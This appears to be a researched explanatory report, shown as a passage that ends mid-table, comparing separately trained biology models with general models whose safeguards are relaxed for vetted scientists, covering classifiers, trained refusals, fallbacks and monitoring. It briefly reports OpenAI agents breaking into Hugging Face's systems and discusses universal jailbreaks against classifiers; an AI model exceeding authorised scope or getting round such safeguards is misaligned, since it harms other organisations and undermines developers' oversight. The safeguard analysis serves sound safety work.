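# Separate biology models and general models with removable safeguards

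## The problem: biology that can heal or harm

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to write replies to requests. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are general assistants, but they have become good enough at biology that OpenAI sells a version for life scientists to companies such as Amgen and Moderna, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Such a model could help someone trying to make a weapon in many of the same ways it can help a scientist working on a vaccine.

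A developer that wants to help scientists without helping weapon makers has to decide who gets the full capability and in what form. Two designs are in use. In one, the developer trains a separate biology model and gives it only to approved users. In the other, the developer keeps a single general model and relaxes its safeguards for approved users.

### Why biology is hard to safeguard

Knowledge or work is dual-use when it serves both legitimate research and the making of weapons, as much of biology does. The two uses can overlap closely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Both jobs involve some danger, so a request for help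 with either would look dangerous to a reader who didn't know who sent it.

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on its models, made the same point in *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times: the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. So a developer cannot simply block a list of topics. It also cannot rely on what users say they are doing because, as Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

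The risk of a biology answer depends on its level of detail as well as its subject. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, a general model from 2025, OpenAI argued that yes-or-no refusals work badly in fields like biology, because a question can often be answered safely in general terms and the answer becomes dangerous only when it is specific enough to act on. OpenAI therefore trained the model to judge the safety of its own answer and help as much as that allows, rather than judge users by their apparent intent. For the general public, this means caution by default. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes giving high-level insights that an expert can use while withholding the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

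Working biologists need the troubleshooting too. As of August 2026, Anthropic routed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design from its public model, Fable 5, to a weaker model, and conceded that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Safeguards cautious enough for the general public block the biologists who have the most to gain, so developers need another arrangement for them.

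It is also hard to know how cautious to be. A developer can test a model's hacking skills inside a simulated network, but testing its biology skills usually requires slow and costly laboratory work, said Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a group that evaluates models for biological risk, in a report carried by The Irish Times. Some of the most informative experiments should not be run at all. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US think tank RAND, pointed out in the same report that no one can test the whole path by having a person build a bioweapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. Most claims about danger in this field come from developers assessing their own products and rest on partial evidence.

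### Who might misuse a model, and what they would still have to do

The people developers worry about differ mainly in what they already have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's danger thresholds, uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's equivalent document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Such a person can read a textbook but lacks tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down.

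A trained individual, such as someone with a doctorate and several years of laboratory work, already has some of that know-how. A model would probably help this person mainly by supplying expertise from outside their field. Groups can pool skills and money. Several people who work on biological risk cited Aum Shinrikyo to The Irish Times' source. The cult released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. That attack was chemical, so it is better evidence of such groups' motive and organisation than of how difficult biology is.

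State programmes are at the far end, with their own laboratories, budgets and specialists. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that access to frontier models could speed these up. In an interview with RAND, Guerra said that a model's safeguards might stop a lone actor but doubted that they would slow a sophisticated state. The two positions are compatible, because a state might save time with a good model and still manage without one. This suggests that safeguards are mainly effective against individuals and smaller groups.

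All of these actors would need more than a model's answer to carry out an attack. Guerra called getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. Attackers would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. They would face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. OpenAI also counts physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

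Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has five stages and the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the odds to 90% at one stage, the overall chance rises to only about 6%, but if it does so at every stage, the overall chance rises to 59%. Real stages are not independent, and a patient attacker can try again, so these figures are not estimates of real risk. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which says that errors compound from step to step, that one weak step can hold back a whole project, and that a sudden change in risk is most likely once success at each step is fairly high. On this view, a model that knows one dangerous fact is less worrying than one that can help competently at every stage.

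Defenders can intervene at several points in the same chain. Guerra describes a strategy that combines limits on information, including model safeguards and managed access, with screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack quickly and trace it to its source. Choosing between a separate biology model and a general model with relaxed safeguards affects only the limits on information.

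### How a model comes to answer or refuse

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Once training has fixed the weights, they determine how the model responds. A general model is trained for many kinds of task, including biology. No one has to add the biology on purpose. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, explained that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions, so the model learns virology and genetic engineering along with everything else.

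Further training adjusts a model's existing weights using new material. Because the weights change, the result is strictly a different model, though it may behave like the old one on most subjects.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, which makes the tendency to refuse part of the weights. The refusal boundary is the line between the requests a model answers and those it declines. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that runs alongside the main one, screens requests or answers, and triggers a block when it detects disallowed content. Sometimes it instead triggers a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model, as happens with Fable 5.

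Refusals are built into the model, but classifiers run around it, so a developer can switch a classifier off for one customer without changing the weights. Evaluators make use of this. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes testing a single version of an OpenAI model in several configurations: with its full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with neither the classifiers nor the model's own refusals.

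Trusted access means giving vetted people or organisations capabilities that the public does not get. Vetting replaces some of the protection that refusals or classifiers provided. Whether a capability is worth restricting depends on its uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with the model than with the other resources available to them. If a student succeeds at a laboratory task 20% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 35% of the time with a model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that only repeats what is in the textbooks provides no uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

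The "other resources" in this definition are hard to pin down because they now include other models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards after release. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models, found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If a would-be attacker can already get most of the help from open-weight models, one more closed model provides less uplift.

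### The capability thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined in advance the levels of biological capability that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic distinguishes between non-novel and novel weapons production in its policy, and calls the corresponding capabilities CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards (the safety documents it issues with each model).

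| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | What the developer plans in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before any external release |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, continued testing, security for the weights |
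| Critical (OpenAI) | An expert; or no one, if the model can do the work through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a novel weapon from end to end, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1 across more uses, and warnings to policymakers about specific threats |

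High and CB-1 are similar, but CB-1 includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's wording for High covers only creating the threat. Critical and CB-2 differ more. OpenAI's definition of Critical asks whether a model could enable an expert to do something new, or could do the work without people. Anthropic defines CB-2 by whether a model could substitute for scarce expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. It imagines the user as a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. A model might meet one definition and not the other, so the two ratings are not equivalent.

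Both companies also measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. For help to novices, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each freely available model would lower the measured uplift of the next, and the thresholds would become harder to reach as the danger grew. But with one, a model can count as High while adding little to what a person could get today from another developer's open weights.

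These definitions may change. Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold in May. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But OpenAI was still using High and Critical at the end of October. Infobae reported that OpenAI then rated its newest biology product High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, which has its own definitions of the two words.

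The models that matter here currently fall between the lower threshold and the upper one. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its biology model of June 2026, High but not Critical. Anthropic treated Mythos 5, the version of its leading model for vetted users, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed the successor, Mythos 5.1, in the same band, again with some uncertainty. The companies consider the full biological capability of models in this band too dangerous to give the public, but not so dangerous that they must withhold it from everyone.

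### Two designs

The first design is a separately trained biology model. The developer trains a general model further on biology and may also train the new model to refuse less. Only approved organisations can use the new model, while the public keeps using the general one. The clearest case is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5 on additional life-sciences data. OpenAI made trusted access the primary safeguard and trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponisation.

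The second design is a same-weights variant, in which the developer trains one general model and offers it as two products with different safeguards and permitted users. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, its current restricted model, and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas, and vetted life scientists can apply for the advanced capabilities. The idea predates these products. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described vetting some users by hand and giving them models without the usual output classifiers.

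The two designs may look much alike to an approved scientist, who in either case gets answers to questions that the public product would decline. Both also require the developer to check who its customers are, watch for misuse and be able to withdraw access, so the need for vetting is not by itself a reason to train a second model. Any advantage has to come from the second set of weights, and OpenAI's practice gives some reason to doubt that there is one. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, which, Infobae reported, runs on the weights of the company's main general model, GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data. What does a second model give a developer that relaxing the first model's safeguards does not?

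## What counts as a separate biology model

OpenAI called GPT-Rosalind a "purpose-built model" for the life sciences at its launch in April 2026, and used "purpose-built" again in June for a version it had trained further on biology. The phrase was still on the product page, OpenAI's *Rosalind*, after the October release of GPT-Rosalind-6, which according to Infobae had no biology training of its own. Customers may not have noticed the change of design, because OpenAI had promised eligible organisations each new Rosalind model as it came out. Anthropic's names can mislead in the opposite direction, since Fable and Mythos are the same model.

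OpenAI also uses the Rosalind name for products that are not models, such as Rosalind Workbench, a workspace with built-in scientific tools. OpenAI's life-sciences plugins, which connect a model to biological databases and analysis software, also work with its ordinary models. In the interview *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research, said that Rosalind would bring deeper knowledge of biochemistry to the plugins but that the workflows "will run well with GPT-5.5", the general model of the time. Good results from a Rosalind product don't by themselves show how much the model's weights contributed.

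### Four questions

A more useful test is whether a biology product differs from a general model in its weights, its training data, the requests it refuses and its users.

The weights matter most because they hold what a model has learned. Two products with the same weights have the same knowledge of biology and differ only in how much of it each user can access. If the weights differ, someone has trained one of the models further or from scratch, but not necessarily to teach it more biology. A developer could retrain a general model only to decline fewer questions, which would change its weights without adding any knowledge of biology. The training data therefore has to be checked separately.

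A developer can move the refusal boundary without new training, for example by switching off a classifier for one customer. A developer can also build a movable boundary into the weights. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its main general model, describes training the model so that its boundary can be made more conservative for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. One set of weights can therefore have more than one refusal boundary. Changing who can use a model is even easier. A developer can restrict any model to approved customers, so restricted access is poor evidence that a model is separate.

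The table applies the four questions to the two kinds of product already described and to Evo 2, a model that works on DNA sequences.

| System | Compared with | Weights | Training data | Refusal boundary | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | A general language model | Different from the start | DNA sequences instead of mostly text | None in the usual sense, as it takes sequences and not requests | Anyone, because the weights are open |
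| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Different, after further training | Additional life-sciences data | Looser for biology, unchanged for cybersecurity | Approved organisations only |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra | The same, according to Infobae | The same, according to Infobae | Looser for biology | Approved organisations only |
| Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | The same | The same | Looser | Vetted users only |

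Only GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a language model that its developer trained separately for biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 and Mythos 5 are variants that have the same weights as general models, and Evo 2 is a different kind of system.

### Biological design tools

Evo 2 is a biological design tool, meaning a model that is trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein data and predicts or designs sequences and structures. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its collaborators trained it on DNA from across the tree of life. A user gives it a DNA sequence, and it estimates how plausible the sequence is or extends it.

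AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known tool of this general kind. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its latest version also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* contrasts AlphaFold with GPT-Rosalind, a language model that writes hypotheses, protocols and research plans. A language model can work with AlphaFold by helping a scientist choose a protein to study, using AlphaFold's prediction of its shape, and suggesting what to do next.

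Developers have to protect the two kinds of system differently. A language model usually receives a request with some context, which the model or a classifier can judge. A design tool may receive only a sequence, with no hint of what the user wants it for. Its developer has to rely more on choosing the training data or controlling who can use the tool, and can no longer control who uses it once the weights are published.

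Specialised biology models and general models are getting harder to tell apart by what they can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that designed new protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code, without calling a specialised model to generate the designs. An internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many of the design tasks. Adapting a specialised model to a new kind of input takes software changes or more training, but the researchers could switch GPT-6.2 between tasks by rewriting the prompt. For example, they asked it to predict where and how a small molecule would bind to a protein. When they already knew which two atoms formed a bond, they included that in the prompt and asked how the rest of the molecule would fit.

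These are OpenAI's own results. The GPT-6 models were clearly weaker at predicting a complete protein structure, which is what AlphaFold is for. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, but specialised models had helped to supply the sequences and select the candidates, so the tests do not show that a general model can design such proteins alone.

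Even so, a general model can now do part of a design tool's work, so a classification based on abilities would have to change with every release. A classification based on the model's training data and the inputs it accepts would be more stable. The results also suggest that a developer can produce a model that is good at designing proteins without setting out to make a biology model.

### How OpenAI built each GPT-Rosalind

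OpenAI launched the first GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 without disclosing which model it had built on. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes better use of tools and a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics, but not the base model. At a press briefing, the company referred only to its "newest internal models", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. GPT-5.4 is a plausible candidate because it was OpenAI's latest flagship and the model OpenAI compared Rosalind with. But "internal" could equally mean an unreleased model.

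The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* called the model "fine-tuned", which means that an existing model was trained further on narrower material. That is probably right, although OpenAI's announcement did not use the term. OpenAI also did not describe the training data or say whether Rosalind would refuse less than its general models. It gave a definite answer to only one of the four questions, the one about users, who at first had to be qualified enterprise customers in the United States.

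OpenAI documented the next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, much better. In the system card, published on 3 June, OpenAI named GPT-5.5 as the base model. Further training on life-sciences data and on refusing less changed both the model's capabilities and which requests it refused. OpenAI judged the model comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology and left its cybersecurity refusals unchanged.

OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on the creation of biological threats, so a separate biology model is not necessarily where a developer puts dangerous training material. OpenAI described the extra data as related to beneficial life-sciences work, and its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* highlighted improvements in medicinal chemistry and genomics. Most of what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 knows about viruses presumably came from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI distributed far more widely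 with a stricter refusal boundary.

OpenAI also changed the safeguards around the model. Its widely distributed flagship models have automated monitors that can block a potentially unsafe answer in real time. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI replaced real-time blocking with vetting, the model's remaining refusals, contractual security requirements, and monitoring that could lead to a review or the loss of access. So even the clearest example of a separately trained model depended partly on relaxed safeguards, as general models with removable safeguards do.

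With the June release, OpenAI opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide, still as a research preview. On 11 September it ended the preview and made GPT-Rosalind generally available to eligible organisations, with published prices to take effect on 5 October. "Generally available" is a commercial term here, and organisations still had to apply and pass OpenAI's review.

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October, with the same eligibility rules as version 5.5. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no further tuning.

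The type of safety document OpenAI published for GPT-Rosalind-6 fits that account but adds little support for it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 but a full system card for GPT-6 Cyber, a more recent specialised model. However, OpenAI also issued an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, which has its own version number, so an addendum does not reliably indicate shared weights.

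If Infobae is right, OpenAI built no later model from the weights it trained for version 5.5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so it cannot have inherited those weights. OpenAI may still have trained Astra on the same life-sciences data. In that case the general model would have received the specialist training, and "the same training data" could include a great deal of biology.

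A product that scores higher on biology than the general model may have exactly the same weights, because changing what a model refuses can change its score. OpenAI tested the models on a set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological risk, and Infobae reported that Astra refused 29.2% of them, GPT-Rosalind-6 9.4% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 1.8%. Refusals did not count as correct answers, and Astra scored 63.3% while GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. The difference in refusals is large enough to account for the gap in scores.

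GPT-Rosalind-6 also refused about five times as often as the version it replaced, possibly because training a model to refuse less moves its refusal boundary further than adjusting a general model does. But the two versions come from different general models, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method.

Infobae does not explain how OpenAI gets two refusal rates from one set of weights. OpenAI described Astra's adjustable boundary as a way to make the model stricter for suspicious users. An obvious possibility is that the company also uses it to make the model more permissive for approved users, but this is an inference. Different standing instructions to the model, or different classifiers around it, could have a similar effect.

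### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave reasons of usefulness for building a specialised model. At the April launch, it noted that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from choosing a biological target to US approval, and argued that gains at the earliest stages compound later. It attributed part of the delay to scientists having to work across large volumes of literature, specialised databases, experimental data and changing hypotheses, and said a model optimised for that work should help them do it faster. It also said it had the computing power to keep training and improving such models on real scientific tasks.

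OpenAI cited safety as a reason to restrict access. It wanted to reach the scientists best placed to advance human health "while maintaining strong safeguards against biological misuse". The Next Web interpreted the restriction as a direct response to dual-use risk, and OpenAI said in June that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was not broadly available because some advanced biological capabilities are dual-use. That reason applies equally to a variant that has the same weights as a general model.

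OpenAI did not claim in the April announcement or the June system card that it had trained a second model to keep dangerous biology out of the first. It also released the free life-sciences plugin to help researchers use its general models more effectively for biology, which is some evidence against that motive. A developer might well have a safety reason for a second set of weights, but attributing that motive to OpenAI is an inference.

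Neither Infobae's report nor OpenAI's product page explains why GPT-Rosalind-6 is not a separately trained model. The most likely explanation may be that the general model had caught up with the specialist. Version 6 beat version 5.5 on all three life-sciences tests that Infobae cites, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and used the largest reasoning budget it had tried. If a new general model beats the previous specialist model without extra training, another round of specialist training is harder to justify, because its result would have to improve on a stronger general model. OpenAI would also have to repeat the work for each new general model or let the specialist fall behind.

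Part of the training for version 5.5 was meant to reduce refusals. If OpenAI uses Astra's adjustable boundary for approved scientists, that would have removed another reason to retrain. OpenAI may also have wanted to give biologists Astra's capabilities quickly, and may train a specialised version later. These explanations are all inferences, and OpenAI may have had several reasons.

### GPT-6 Cyber: training for behaviour

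OpenAI still uses separate training for other fields. In early November 2026, within days of GPT-Rosalind-6, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it made by training GPT-6 Astra further for security work, such as finding flaws in software, checking whether an attacker could use them, and repairing them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first offered the model only to selected, approved customers. GPT-6 Cyber had further training of its own, unlike GPT-Rosalind-6, so it is a separate model under the weights question as well as a restricted product.

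According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. The gains on tasks that Astra attempted suggest that the training added skill, because fewer refusals would explain gains only on tasks that Astra refused.

Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a safety test that draws on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. In what appears to be that test, the model left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of trials without special safety instructions and in 100% of trials with them.

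A rate of 99.93% still means about seven lapses in every 10,000 trials. Help Net Security reported no figure for Astra on the same test, so it is unclear how much of the restraint came from the extra training. But the case shows that a developer can have a reason for separate weights besides adding knowledge or reducing refusals.

A biology model could in principle be trained in a similar way, to help only with the research its user has approval for and decline other work. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI instead monitors for activity that departs from a customer's approved purpose, and can narrow or revoke access. Training the model to keep to that purpose could justify a second set of weights even if the general model already knew all the biology a scientist needed. This training would probably be harder than in security testing, where a customer can list the systems in scope. Biology research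 projects seldom have such clear limits, and a legitimate one may change direction after a single unexpected result.

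## How safeguards on a general model are lifted

A developer that keeps one general model has to loosen its safeguards for biologists while keeping them in place for everyone else. The difficulty depends on how many of the safeguards are built into the shared weights and how many run outside the model.

In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its general models of mid-2026 combined protections trained into the models with real-time checks, account-level signals, different access for different users, monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI combined them because, it said, no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

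### From training data to account monitoring

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. It cannot lift this safeguard for one customer by changing a setting, because the weights never contained the missing knowledge. It would have to train the model further, which produces a second set of weights, or supply the missing material with each request.

Developers can also train refusals into a model's weights. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training that general model on demonstrations of correct refusals. Every customer who uses those weights then gets a model that tends to refuse. To remove this tendency for one group, a developer usually has to train the model again, as OpenAI did to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

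Switching off the outer safeguards does not remove these refusals, so evaluators need a special version of the model to test it without them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such versions "railfree" or "helpful-only". A railfree version presumably has different weights from the model on sale.

Developers differ in how much they rely on trained refusals. LatchBio, which benchmarks models on biology tasks, found that nearly all refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on outside moderation. LatchBio also found that Grok's refusals depended on reasoning about the purpose of a task. In some viral engineering tasks, Grok would help to deactivate a virus but not to redesign one. These refusals did not lower Grok's scores on LatchBio's other benchmarks. So trained refusals can be precise, but a developer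 that depends on them has less outside moderation to switch off for an approved biologist.

A developer can change a trained refusal for one customer without a second set of weights if it makes the refusal adjustable during training, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If any setting is looser than the public one, the developer has to make sure the public can't trigger it.

Run-time instructions are text that the developer adds to each request before the model processes it. For example, xAI put a fixed reminder of its safety policy in front of every request that reached Grok 4 Fast through its programming interface. The developer can easily change this layer for one customer by sending different text. But an instruction works only as well as the model has learned to follow it. If a developer has trained a model to refuse a request no matter who asks, telling the model that the user is an approved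 biologist may have little effect.

GPT-Rosalind-6 probably refuses less often because of an instruction or an adjustable boundary. When OpenAI scored the model on questions about biological risk, it also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer. According to Infobae, OpenAI did this to estimate the capability that safety training may hide.

This suggests that the refusals in that test came from training. If so, switching off a classifier would not explain why GPT-Rosalind-6 refused less than Astra. This is an inference, because Infobae's report of the system card does not describe the mechanism.

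Safety classifiers are the easiest layer to lift without changing the others. A developer can disable a classifier for one account, replace it with one that follows looser rules, or change what happens when it detects something. OpenAI did the last of these with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 when it stopped blocking requests in real time but kept automated safety classifiers as a signal of misuse. A classifier that would have blocked a public user's request can instead alert a reviewer to an approved customer's request, and the customer gets an answer without waiting for the review.

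Account monitoring tracks what a customer does over time, because a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to a dangerous project. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI combines classifier signals with information about the account or organisation and sometimes a specialist's review. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

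A developer can also relax monitoring for one customer. By September, Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero data retention, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company promised a system that would store the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where by default the customer would do any human review. But a developer that has loosened other safeguards for a biologist has a strong reason to keep monitoring in place, because it may be the only way to discover that the vetting went wrong.

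### One model, two products

Anthropic's design relies more on classifiers than OpenAI's does. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one model in two versions, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The news report *Behold Mythos!* adds that a setting can make Fable 5 refuse flagged requests instead.

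A fallback inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does, because the user still gets an answer. For this to work, the developer needs another model that is good enough to be useful but weak enough to be safe with the requests it receives.

Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That average covers all Fable users, including programmers and financial analysts who may never have asked about biology. Biologists would have been affected far more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked.

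Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to bioweapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with highly risky biological research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It chose instead to block too much biology so that people in other fields could start using the model.

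Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's safeguards one subject at a time. The first users were cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, who got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Approved biologists and security researchers would then use the same weights with different classifiers switched off.

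With classifiers, a developer can offer every combination of permissions from one model, and can change a customer's permissions without moving the customer to another model. If it relied on fixed trained refusals, it would need separate weights for each combination it wanted to offer. Two restricted subjects allow four combinations, and three allow eight.

The disadvantage is that any refusal Anthropic trains into Fable's weights also applies to Mythos. Mythos does have such refusals, and in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Opus 5 did. But unless Anthropic has an adjustable boundary like Astra's, it can train in only the refusals it wants to apply to every customer, including approved virologists, and it has to rely on classifiers for the dual-use requests those virologists need to make.

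The public product therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, because an attacker who got past them would reach nearly the same model that approved scientists use. Anthropic expects attackers to try, so it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass safeguards across many requests. It said they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But it presented this work as evidence for its cybersecurity classifiers, and said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

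OpenAI's trained refusals need similar upkeep. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. A developer cannot assume that a boundary trained into one version will hold equally well in the next.

### The August revision

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a more precise one. To build it, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules for what content to block or allow, and added detailed exceptions for benign uses. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it created new training data from the revised rules, then retrained and tested the classifier.

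Anthropic explained the change by dividing biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, a safety margin, and clearly benign requests. The safety margin contains requests that are very likely benign but similar enough to dangerous ones that Anthropic blocks them as a precaution. The revision shrank this margin and was not meant to unblock any harmful or dual-use requests.

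In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This most helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals doing clinical tasks. The classifier still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, but by then the fallback model for biology was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so researchers in those fields got answers from a newer model.

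In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as a reduction in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it applied the figure only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be accurate if such requests made up most of the fallbacks, but a working scientist can expect less improvement based on the September one.

Neither description includes the number of fallbacks before the change, so readers can't work out how many remain. Both also omit how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but didn't give a rate.

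Fable 5.1, released in September, still sent questions about life sciences research and development to Opus models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on, and Opus 5 completed most of the biology tasks that the classifiers intercepted, which Anthropic said probably lowered the scores. Biology scores for the public product can therefore partly reflect another model's performance.

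Anthropic offered biologists Mythos 5.1 through its Life Sciences Verification Program, with safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities" and all other safeguards still in place. In June it had planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether for approved researchers. The quoted wording, from September, suggests that these researchers now get looser safeguards rather than none, which would let Anthropic keep blocking requests that no legitimate project needs. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 describes the same basic arrangement.

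### What wrong blocks cost

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a general model receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The developer then revises the classifier so that it wrongly blocks 85% fewer requests and still catches 95% of the malicious ones.

| | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Other requests wrongly blocked |
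|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | 5 | About 200,000 |
| Revised classifier | 95 | 5 | About 30,000 |

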